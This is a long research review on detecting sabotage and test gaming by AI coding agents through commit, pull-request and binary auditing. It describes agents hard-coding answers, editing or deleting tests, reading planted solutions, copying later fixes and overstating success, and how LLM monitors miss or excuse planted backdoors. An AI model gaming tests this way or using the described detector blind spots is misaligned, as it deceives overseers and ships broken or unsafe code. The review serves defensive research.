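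Lily is meant to check each commit as it arrives. Running it on past commits is harder because somebody has to get the old versions to compile and run under a fuzzer. Kokkonis and colleagues found this so laborious that they tested a sample instead of whole histories. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The database program SQLite has 12,843 commits since 2016, and checking them at ten minutes each would take one machine about 89 days.

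### Language models and the XZ Utils update

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tested, but a language model can also consider whether a piece of code fits the program's purpose. In *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) tried this on compiled programs, the machine-code files that users install. A conventional tool compares the old and new files, lists the added, deleted and modified functions (named units of code), and translates them back into roughly readable code. A language model then summarises each function, starting with those that don't depend on other changed functions.

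The model also rates each function as none, low, medium or high on five scales. Two concern what the function does: how sensitive its behaviour is (B), and how sensitive the resources are that it uses (R). The other three concern possible damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), for example by sending out passwords, overwriting files or disabling a service. Each rating becomes a number, from 0 for none to 0.6 for high on the first two scales and 0.56 on the others. A formula combines them:

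S = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − R)

M = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

score = 5.3 × S + 6.1 × M, or 0 if M = 0.

A function scores 6.5 out of 10 if it has medium ratings for behaviour and resources (0.35 each), a high rating for confidentiality and no other damage. The five or ten highest-scoring functions go back to a language model, which considers whether the changes suit the project's description and then answers "malicious" or "benign".

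For the test, the researchers wrote three pieces of malware (one that encrypts files for ransom, one that gives an attacker remote access, and one that attacks other servers) and added them to six open-source projects. With the best settings, GPT-5 mini reached a precision of 98% and a detection rate of 64%.

The measured precision is much higher than it would be in practice, because three of every four updates in the test were malicious. A precision of 0.98 corresponds to about four false alarms on the 98 clean updates, and the separate results for two of the projects, OpenSSL and tar, suggest about twice as many. The false alarm rate is therefore roughly 4% to 8%, at least twenty times Lily's rate on commits, although an update between releases is a much larger change than a commit. Udeshi and colleagues suspect that the model made mistakes on OpenSSL and tar because these programs legitimately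 do sensitive things, such as encrypting data and reading folders.

They also applied the method to the real XZ Utils backdoor, comparing the compromised version 5.6.0 with the earlier 5.4.7. The update changed 79 functions. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini placed the malicious ones among their five highest scores, but their verdicts were less consistent. GPT-5 described one of the malicious functions as "atypical for liblzma", the library the attacker had altered.

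| Model that wrote the summaries | Verdict by GPT-5 | Verdict by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | malicious | malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | malicious | benign |

GPT-5 recognised the attack from GPT-5 mini's summaries, but GPT-5 mini itself did not. GPT-5's success is encouraging, but the case study includes no harmless XZ update, so it does not show whether GPT-5 would have called one malicious too. The attack had also been public for more than a year, so the models may have learned about it in training.

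### Finding suspicious code and then excusing it

Other tests have also shown that noticing the relevant code does not guarantee judging it correctly. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in several open-source network programs and gave AI agents the compiled files and tools for analysing them. The agents had no earlier version for comparison, so they had to search the whole program. On most tasks, they had to name the backdoor's exact location to succeed.

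One of these backdoors, seven lines of code in the network server dnsmasq, ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the instruction that ran the command. It then treated this as a legitimate feature of dnsmasq, which does run scripts in some circumstances, and did not check where the command came from.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors. Across all models, 28% of attempts on clean programs wrongly reported a backdoor or other problem, but the rate varied widely between models. Quesma, the software company behind the test, reports on its results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, that one version of GPT-5.2 found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a 17% false alarm rate. The whole benchmark has 33 tasks, so GPT-5.2 had only a few clean programs on which to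 raise a false alarm. Grabowski and colleagues consider a false alarm rate below 0.001% necessary for practical use, since nearly all software is harmless, and a test of this size cannot measure such a rate. Newer models may well do better, as the best score rose from 21% to 49% in the year to February 2026.

### Language models as reviewers of pull requests

An auditor of a repository usually has the source code and the pull requests, which are easier to read than machine code. The monitoring company Datadog has a language model check every pull request in its own repositories, nearly 10,000 a week. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the system in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. The model receives the changed lines with some context, such as the author and the type of repository, then answers "malicious" or "benign" and gives a reason. The system splits very large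 changes into pieces and flags the whole pull request if the model labels any piece malicious.

Lamb and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.03%, down from over 10% in early prototypes. At Datadog's volume, that would be about three false alarms a week. They also report a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes the system passes) above 93.5%. If the system passes nearly all harmless changes, its detection rate must be at least about 87%.

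These would be the best figures for any detector described so far, but they come from a company that sells the tool. The test set contained hundreds of pull requests, too few to measure a false alarm rate of 0.03%, because a single false alarm among 1,000 would be 0.1%. That rate more likely comes from the months in which Datadog ran the system on its own code and its security staff checked each alarm. The staff used those alarms to improve the instructions and exclude patterns known to be safe, so another company would probably start with more false alarms. In a later post, Datadog says the system has caught penetration tests (attacks that a company commissions on itself), activity by outside researchers looking for rewards, and real attacks, but it doesn't say how many attacks the system missed.

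Language models can also search for malicious code on a much larger scale. In *MalTotal*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds sensitive operations in a repository, extracts the code around them and asks a language model whether it is malicious. They ran it on 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338 and found 564 previously unknown malicious ones, about 0.5%. However, the tool judges whole repositories, and many malicious repositories exist only to spread malware, which makes them easier to recognise than one bad commit in a genuine project.

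Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, tested attacks closer to sabotage by a contributor. They used Claude Code to plant 208 of them in ten real projects, including the web framework Django and the ticket-selling system Pretix. Many loosen a rule about permissions or how money moves. For each attack, the researchers wrote a program that exploits the flaw to prove that it works. They also confirmed that the project's relevant tests still passed, so an auditor relying on those tests would have missed all 208 attacks.

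Six automated review systems, each combining a reviewing tool with a language model, then examined the pull requests. They detected 42% to 79% of attacks when the whole attack was in one pull request, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best. The three systems tested in the hardest condition detected only 16% to 22%. In one set of runs, access to the repository's history raised detection by 4 to 11 percentage points.

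The study reports no false alarm rate, so the 79% may include reviewers that complain about nearly everything. But a review counted as a detection only if it identified the planted attack and the pull request responsible, which guards against vague complaints. One reviewer accurately described two changes that together weakened a login feature, but reported no problem because it took them for a deliberate tradeoff between security and convenience. Claude made a similar mistake with dnsmasq, where it found the right code but gave it an innocent explanation.

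### Real flaws put back

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) reverses 150 commits that had fixed publicly known security flaws and presents each reversal as a pull request with a false but plausible description. This is closer than any planted backdoor to an agent removing a security check and calling it a clean-up. Eight language models had to approve or reject each pull request, with instructions that did not mention security.

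The three best models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected about 70% or more of the changes even with the most persuasive descriptions. The weaker models rejected fewer than 40% with some descriptions. The same model often rejected a change under one description and approved it under another, so its verdict depended partly on what the author claimed about the code.

The test may understate how well the models would perform in real use, for two reasons. Melo and colleagues kept only the roughly 1,000 pull requests that had fooled at least one of two small models, and both of those models were among the eight tested. They also merged the earlier commits into one so that a model couldn't notice that a change undid a recent fix. A real auditor has those earlier commits and can check for this.

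The researchers tested no harmless pull requests, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. They partly corrected for this by checking whether each rejection named the security problem. For flaws in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, Claude Opus 4.7 named the problem in 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. When they failed to, they had often described the programming error but not how an attacker could use it. Claude Opus 4.7 called the pull request deceptive or an attempted attack in about a quarter of its reviews, and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, so most of these rejections would do little to help an auditor tell sabotage from error.

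A narrower check compares a commit's message with its code. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), six language models found on average 86% of the commits whose messages did not match their code, with a precision of 80%. Such a check might have exposed the PHP backdoor that its author called a typo fix. However, carelessness can also cause a mismatch, and a saboteur can easily avoid one.

### Deleted tests and loosened checks

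Almost all of these detectors look for code that does something an attacker would want, which is only part of what an auditor of coding agents looks for. Lily shows this limit most clearly. It can't detect that an agent has deleted a test, because the program itself still behaves as before. The online shop's tax fix would also pass, because a program makes the same system calls whether it computes 8.24 or 8.25.

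Lily may miss a loosened security check, because a server that accepts a request it should have refused may make the same calls as it does for any accepted request. The closest case in Lily's test is a backdoor in Sudo, a program that lets permitted users run commands with administrator rights. The planted change made Sudo accept a hard-coded login, and Lily flagged it in all 20 runs. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the backdoor adds a secret login rather than removing a check.

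Lily's other backdoors are mostly more drastic. Ten of the 13 are synthetic, including the one in Sudo. Six of those ten let an attacker run commands or code, and two others encrypt or delete the user's home folder. Lily caught the synthetic backdoors in 92% of runs on commits and the three real ones, from PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, in 83%. With only three real cases, this difference could be due to chance. An agent that wanted to pass its tests would have no reason to add such backdoors, and a malicious one could choose something much less conspicuous.

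Language models can examine more than system calls, and the results on reversed fixes show that the better ones can recognise many loosened checks. None of these studies set out to measure whether the models notice tampered tests, though other researchers have examined this by using language models as judges of test gaming. One approval in the study by Melo and colleagues suggests that models can have difficulty with it. GPT-5.5 accepted a pull request that restored an insecure automatic login method, and gave as one of its reasons that the tests had changed to match.

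## Experiments on agents that game tests

GPT-5.5's trust in the changed tests is worrying because developers train coding agents to make tests pass. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team prepares such tasks for its Qwen models. The team takes a pull request that fixed a bug, separates the fix from its tests and returns the project to its earlier state. The tests fail on the old code, and the model earns the reward if they pass on its new code. The reward depends only on the final state of the repository, so a model that copies the original fix earns as much as one that works it out.

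The team used an automated review to look for shortcuts in its training runs. In 30% of runs, the model fitted its code too closely to the tests it could see. In 21% it searched the repository's history, in 8% it interfered with the scripts that run the tests, and in 4% it tampered with the tests or their expected results. Most of these shortcuts didn't help the model succeed, probably because the team had already closed many loopholes. Runs with tampered tests succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Runs in which the model retrieved an existing solution succeeded 72% of the time.

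The team also penalised shortcuts during training. Its monitor then flagged 1.3% of attempts on three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), compared with 38% for a model trained without the penalty. The team used the same monitor to apply the penalty and measure the result, so the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever the monitor could detect. Counting flagged attempts, the pass rate was 61% with the penalty and 69% without it, which suggests that shortcuts had inflated the higher figure.

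Bad code can pass tests that nobody has tampered with. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed their tests, all from the data used to train an open coding agent. Rajan ran each one beside the original fix, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, but a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Training on one of these rewards a model for dropping two security checks from a login component, including the one that required an encrypted connection.

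### Three detectors on contest problems

Gabor and colleagues built their benchmark, EvilGenie, from 154 hard contest-style programming problems. An agent gets ten minutes in a folder with four files: the problem, an unfinished solution, test cases with expected answers, and a script that runs the tests. The agent can read and edit all four files, and its program can take the expected answers directly from the test case file.

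Nine of the problems are ambiguous, for example because the tests accept only one of several correct answers. A program written without gaming the tests has little chance of passing some of these. The other 145 problems are unambiguous, and the three commercial agents' results on them are as follows.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
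| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

A heuristic solution works on some inputs and guesses on the rest, for example by solving small cases properly and answering 0 for every large one. The researchers call this misaligned but not gaming, since it may be the agent's best effort. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. These counts are weaker evidence of a willingness to cheat, because hard-coding was sometimes nearly the only way to pass.

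Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors. For the first, they held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The second flagged any editing or deletion of a test file. The third was an LLM judge that read the problem and the finished program and assessed whether the program was gaming the tests. A person then reviewed the flagged submissions. The researchers spot-checked some unflagged submissions and assumed the rest were honest, so they could have missed gaming that none of the detectors caught.

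The paper reports the judges' errors only for Codex and Claude Code. Its outcome tables imply 11 real cases of gaming across the two agents, but elsewhere it gives the number as 12.

| Detector | Gaming found (of 11) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 6 | 3 honest programs and 3 heuristic ones |
| Edits to test files | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 9 | 3 |

The held-out tests missed five cases. Two of these passed every test. In the other three, the agent had hard-coded only some of the answers and also failed the visible tests, so the detector was not applied to them. The detector flagged three honest programs, which were too slow or did not handle a rare case, and each failed one held-out test. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the visible and held-out tests, although they were wrong in general.

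Both of GPT-5's misses came from a problem with an incorrect test case. GPT-5 was given the program but not the tests, so it could not detect that a strange answer had been chosen to match a faulty test. An auditor with access to the repository would have both the program and the tests. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 had no known misses and one false alarm, on a legitimate program with an adjustable setting. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors on those problems, but there were so few real cases that the ranking of the better judges means little.

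The edit detector flagged only Gemini CLI. In one case the agent had changed the test script, which the researchers count as gaming, although its program also passed the original script. In at least five others it deleted the script after passing the tests, apparently because it had learned to clean up its own temporary files. The program was correct in every flagged case. The agents that hard-coded answers didn't edit the test files, so an auditor who looked only for changed tests would have missed them.

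### Judges in larger projects

A contest program is short and comes with an exact statement of what it should do. The earlier *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) suggests that judging is much harder in real projects. The researchers changed tests to contradict the written task, told agents to follow the task, and counted every pass as gaming. When they changed one expected value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects and 2.9% of the contest problems.

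Claude models then read transcripts of what each agent did and wrote. They caught 86–89% of the gaming on contest problems but only 42–65% in the larger projects. In one case that the judging model missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program use new setting names instead of obsolete ones. It kept giving priority to an obsolete name, as the altered test required, and described this as backward compatibility. A commit message could give the same excuse, and a reviewer who did not compare it closely with the task might well accept it.

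Gabor and colleagues object that many of the "cheats" in this experiment correct a faulty test, which a user might want even if the instructions forbid it. The online shop's tax fix raises the same doubt. Zhong and colleagues know which tests in their experiment are wrong because they altered them, but an auditor usually doesn't know whether a test is wrong.

Judges may do better when they can compare one transcript with others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests this with TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts that Claude Code wrote to imitate real sessions. Three software engineers checked the transcripts, of which 268 contain gaming and 249 do not. The gaming takes 54 forms, from altering tests to writing code that does little beyond satisfying a style checker. Judges saw either one transcript or a group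 of five or ten.

GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% in groups. The paper calls this score a "detection rate", but it isn't the share of gaming that the judge caught. It is a macro F1 score. For each class,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and the macro score is normally the average of the F1 for gaming and the F1 for harmless transcripts. On a set divided almost evenly, as this one is, a judge that called everything harmless would score about 33% and a coin toss about 50%. The 45% is therefore very poor, and it probably reflects judges that seldom flagged anything. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was right whenever it flagged a single transcript but missed most of the gaming. It also gained the most from groups of ten, improving by 34 percentage points.

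The judges did better when more of the transcripts in a group were harmless. This is encouraging for audits, because most commits in a project are also harmless. Each transcript had its own scenario, so the judges were mostly comparing unrelated tasks rather than repeated attempts at one task. That also suits audits, because an auditor rarely has repeated attempts but could easily group an agent's commits. Nobody has tested whether the benefit carries over from transcripts to commits.

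Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges often missed gaming when the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had been open about its shortcut, because they treated either as a sign that nothing was wrong. Judges also dismissed degenerate code as poor engineering. They were best at recognising mechanical tricks, such as altered tests, and worst at recognising tricks that depend on the purpose of the work, such as misuse of a tool or of leaked information.

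Even a full transcript may not be enough to detect gaming. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model classified 40 transcripts with 36% accuracy, worse than guessing. It missed 65% of the gaming and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The transcripts showed what the agent had tried but not which files the scoring system used, so it was unclear whether the attempt had affected the score.

A detector with access to the model itself can do far better. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 173,561 labelled transcripts from one small model, Qwen3-8B, using both the model's internal states and features of the files it produced. The detector reached an average AUC of 0.997, meaning it almost always ranked a gaming attempt above an honest one at the same problem. An auditor working from a repository has the files but not the internal states.

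### Programs built around their tests

Gaming can also lie in the design of a whole program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 large tasks, such as writing a database, a compiler or an operating system kernel. The reference solutions range from 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The agent sees a full description of the program and a set of tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then combine these features without adding any requirement that the description lacks. The researchers measure gaming as

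gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the experiment chose which version to improve next. Gaps were larger on larger tasks, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Task size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

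The most blatant case involved a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, recorded their outputs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked the table above the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

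Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database could join two tables and could group results, but it failed when a query grouped the results of a join. It passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones.

This may not be gaming. The researchers say it is not deliberate, and a programmer who found the task too difficult might produce the same code. They also found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if lack of skill were a main cause. Adding visible tests did not reliably narrow the gaps. Tests that combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but increased the compiler's by 25 points.

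Even when a person supervises an agent, its code can do worse on hidden tests than on visible ones. The researchers also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under a person's direction. The visible tests were a well-known collection of C programs, and the compiler passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the hidden tests. Most of its failures involved invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The compiler accepted these programs because the visible tests included only valid ones. Some security checks could fail in the same way if a project tests only requests that the program should accept.

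An auditor could spot the table of stored answers by reading the code, which would quickly show that the compiler can't compile. The database's fault is harder to spot. Its features lack a shared structure, but no single commit would reveal this because each would add a plausible feature with a passing test. Running new tests on the finished program would expose the fault.

### Looking up the answer

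Some agents look for an existing solution instead of writing their own. To detect this, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder called "admin" to each of 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work. The folder held the reference solution and the tests used for scoring, and a small monitoring program recorded whenever the agent opened either.

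Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told of a possible information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
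| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The record proves, without a judge's interpretation, that an agent opened a file, but not that the agent used what it read. It also misses any form of gaming that the researchers did not plant an opportunity for. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. Under the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, before the agents had spent long on the problem.

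The figures for runs without a warning probably overstate cheating. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the printed text only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. Other cases are harder to excuse, such as one in which GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents but ran the scripts in it, reasoning that this might not count as reading.

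The same researchers ran four of these models, all except Gemini, on the two older benchmarks. The models gamed 78–100% of the impossible tasks but at most 2% of a sample from EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but gamed the impossible tasks least often. The gaming rate therefore depends on the opportunity as much as on the model, and no single figure measures how often an agent will game tests in a given project.

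Agents can find opportunities to cheat that nobody planted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025), part of the US standards body NIST, searched transcripts of its past tests for cheating. Its tool had three language models read each transcript and rate their confidence that it showed a given kind of cheating, then averaged their scores. People then checked the cases in which cheating had succeeded.

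Many of these records came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs that open-source projects have since fixed. OpenAI's o3 solved two of 498 tasks after reading newer versions of the code online. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits that remained in the repository's history, although CAISI found no case where it saw the fix for its task. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but did not solve the problem. In one, it disabled a failing check. The same model also edited tests in eight tasks, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests first.

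Later work found agents that did copy the fix. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, working on Django, found the future fix in the history and submitted the same change, including its explanatory comments. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), removing later commits from 300 tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 percentage points and raised none of the eight models' scores. Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every model tested searched for the answer even when the environment could not reveal it, mostly on the hardest problems.

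An agent can cheat by copying later commits only on a benchmark, because a project still in development has none. Searching a project's earlier commits is normal and often sensible. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that repaired a security flaw by following a change in the history almost line for line, and that called this change the fix pattern used before. A maintainer would probably be pleased with such a repair in daily work, but on a benchmark it means the history leaked the answer.

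### What the commits would show

These experiments show the traces that each form of gaming leaves in the files. An auditor could expect to find these traces if the agent committed its work, but none of the experiments tested whether a detector could find the gaming from a repository's history.

| Form of gaming | Trace in the commits | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Editing, skipping or deleting tests | Changed or missing lines in the test files | Whether the old test was wrong or out of date |
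| Disabling a check in the program | A short deletion or a line turned into a comment | Whether the program still needed the check |
| Hard-coding answers | Values or conditions in the program that match the tests | Whether they have a legitimate purpose |
| Changing how the program compares values | Unusual comparison code | Whether anything except the tests needs it |
| Heuristic or disconnected design | The whole program, often with no suspicious line | Whether it works on new tests |
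| Reading hidden answers or tests | None, unless the agent copied recognisable code | How the agent arrived at its solution |
| Looking up a later fix | None in itself, though the code may match a published fix | Whether the agent saw that fix |
| Attempts abandoned before the commit | None | Whether there were any |

Edited tests are the easiest of these to find. The test files can also help an auditor judge whether code hard-codes answers. A special case for one odd input looks much more suspicious if that input appears in a test but nowhere in the task.

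With copied solutions, by contrast, the committed code may be perfectly good. The Django change was correct because it was the project's own fix. An auditor who cares only about the software would have no objection, but checking whether the agent follows instructions requires a record of what it read.

The trace that gaming leaves also depends on the model. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder gamed tests mainly by modifying them. When a single expected value was wrong, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases into the program. An audit that searched only for changed tests would have undercounted gaming by the OpenAI models. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

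Failed attempts also matter, because they show what an agent was willing to do. *FrogNano* (2026) therefore records separately whether an agent attempted to game the test and whether the attempt could have changed the score. CAISI found many more attempts than successes. An agent that tries to cheat, fails and then solves the problem honestly may leave the same commit as an agent that never tried to cheat.

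### Gaming without concealment

The agents in these experiments had unusually good opportunities to cheat. Some had the expected answers in the same folder, some faced tests that could be passed only by cheating, and some found the solution in a folder that the researchers had planted. Real projects offer such opportunities less often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of the real sessions it studied.

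Many of the agents also made little effort to hide their cheating. In one impossible task, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, and added a comment explaining that this would satisfy the tests. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that gave a different answer the second time a test called it, with a comment naming the test. Anyone reading those commits could find the cheat from the comments alone. A saboteur would have no reason to write such comments, so detection rates measured on this code are probably higher than they would be for sabotage.

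The more basic difference is that an agent gaming the tests fails to do the task, whereas a saboteur can do it properly and add something harmful. Held-out tests expose unfinished or fake solutions, but they would pass a correct tax calculation with a backdoor beside it unless one of them happened to trigger the backdoor. The 208 attacks that Wang, Cheng and Xie planted in real projects all passed the projects' relevant tests. An LLM judge looking for hard-coded answers might well miss them too.

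Gaming tests may still be connected to sabotage. Rajan points to earlier research in which models that learned to game their training tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. If the connection holds, visible gaming could be a reason to examine the rest of an agent's work more closely. The absence of visible gaming is weaker evidence that the rest of the work is safe. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports on findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Fewer edited tests and hard-coded answers would be welcome, but an agent that meant to do harm could produce a history with neither.

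## What coding agents' ordinary contributions look like

An anomaly detector flags departures from normal activity, so using one on coding agents requires knowing what agents normally do. Much of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that agents made in about 116,000 GitHub projects. Researchers have used it to compare agents with people on how they handle tests, how their security work fares in review and how often their code later needs fixing.

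### The AIDev dataset

AIDev covers Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, and Devin. Milanese et al. explain that its creators identified most agents by the start of the branch name alone (such as "codex/"), and Claude Code by a co-author line in the pull request's description. Pull requests without the expected trace are missing from the dataset.

For detailed work, researchers use a curated set of 33,596 pull requests, with their reviews, comments and changed files, from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). Claude Code made only 1.4% of these pull requests, compared with 29% in a later collection of Java projects for which Milanese et al. combined several traces. Growing use probably explains part of that difference, but the curated set relied on a single trace, which may well have missed many of Claude Code's pull requests.

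The pull requests in the curated set are also concentrated in a few projects. Siddiq and colleagues found that 22 projects supply half of them and that one, mochilang/mochi, supplies 8,913, while the median project has two. An average over the whole set therefore reflects a few very busy projects more than a typical one.

The version of AIDev used in the first testing study includes, for comparison, 6,618 pull requests by people, all from projects with at least 500 stars. The curated data run from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so newer models may behave differently. AIDev doesn't label which pull requests contain tampering or sabotage. If any went unnoticed, a detector trained on the data would learn to treat it as normal work.

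### Tests that agents add, edit and delete

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, compared 6,582 agent-supported pull requests from AIDev with 3,122 by people. They call the first group "human-agent" because developers often choose the task, revise the code or both. Tests changed in 42.9% of the agent-supported pull requests and 40.0% of the human ones. Where tests changed, they made up 40% of all changed lines in the agent-supported group and 23% in the human group.

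The researchers then manually sorted 633 of the pull requests with tests. The clearest differences were in those that changed both the program and its tests.

| Change to test files, alongside changes to the program | Agent-supported | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| Modified | 20.6% | 43.5% |
| Deleted | 0.9% | 4.8% |

On these figures, it would be very unusual for an agent to delete a test file, but the 0.9% is only three pull requests. The study also counts whole files, so removing one test from a file of fifty is recorded only as a modification.

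The October 2026 follow-up by Milanese et al. counts individual tests. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, each with at least ten pull requests by people and ten made with an agent's help. The researchers compared the two groups within each project and adjusted for the size of the change. When all projects were pooled, both groups changed tests about equally often (60.1% for agents and 59.4% for people). Within a typical project, the figures were 55.0% and 45.8%. Pooling hid the difference because agents did much of their work in projects where people change tests less often.

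Agents again added tests more often, and edited and deleted them less often. The table gives the share of pull requests in a typical project that edited or deleted at least one test.

| Tests affected | Edited by people | Edited by agents | Deleted by people | Deleted by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pull requests that change only tests | 73% | 66% | 8% | 5% |
| In mixed pull requests, tests that call the changed code | 26% | 22% | 5% | 4% |
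| In mixed pull requests, tests with no detected link to the changed code | 53% | 45% | 7% | 5% |

The gaps are in the same direction as in the first study, but they are much smaller and vary between projects. Agents edited tests more often than people did in an estimated 26–31% of projects and deleted them more often in 8–30%, depending on the kind of pull request.

### Edited and deleted tests as warning signs

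An alarm for every change to an existing test would be of little use. It would flag at least 45% of agents' pull requests that change both code and tests in a typical project, and about two-thirds of those that change only tests.

Looking only for edits to the checks inside a test helps less than one might expect. Agents removed or rewrote at least one check in 14.0% of their test edits, and people did so in 13.9% of theirs. The online shop's change from 8.25 to 8.24 would count, because Milanese et al. treat a rewritten check as one removed and one added. Agents' edits added or rewrote a check somewhat more often than people's (23.5% and 19.6%), but the count doesn't show whether the new check is stricter or looser than the old one.

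A deleted test is rarer and therefore more informative, though still weak evidence. Suppose 2 in 1,000 of the agents' test-only pull requests involved tampering, and tampering always meant deleting a test. A search for deletions would then raise more than 20 false alarms for each real case of tampering. Some deletions are also unavoidable, because a function's tests must be removed when the function is. Milanese et al. suspect this is why agents and people differ least in deleting tests that call the changed code.

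Test deletions are less common in small changes than in large ones. In mixed pull requests of under 100 lines, both agents and people rarely deleted tests. At 1,000 lines, agents deleted tests with no detected link to the changed code in 9.2% of cases, and people did so in 14.2%. A detector trained on people's commits would therefore underestimate how unusual an agent's deletion is.

The measurement closest to tampering is how often edited tests lost all their own checks. This happened to 458 of the tests that agents edited (0.79%) and 1,658 of those that people edited (0.49%). The cases cluster in a few projects, and in seven of them agents' tests lost their checks clearly more often than people's. Some of these edits may have moved the checks into shared helper code, which the researchers did not inspect. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more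 often than developers do.

### What the added tests check

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) give auditors reasons for caution about taking a growing test suite as reassuring, even though agents mostly add tests. They found that half of 4,387 agent pull requests that changed Java or Python program code did not change the tests. They then measured coverage, the share of changed lines that run at least once during testing, for the merged pull requests that they could build and run.

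| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests with tests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 23 of 64 | 136 of 605 |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. A flaw in those lines would pass every existing test, so a saboteur would not need to tamper with them.

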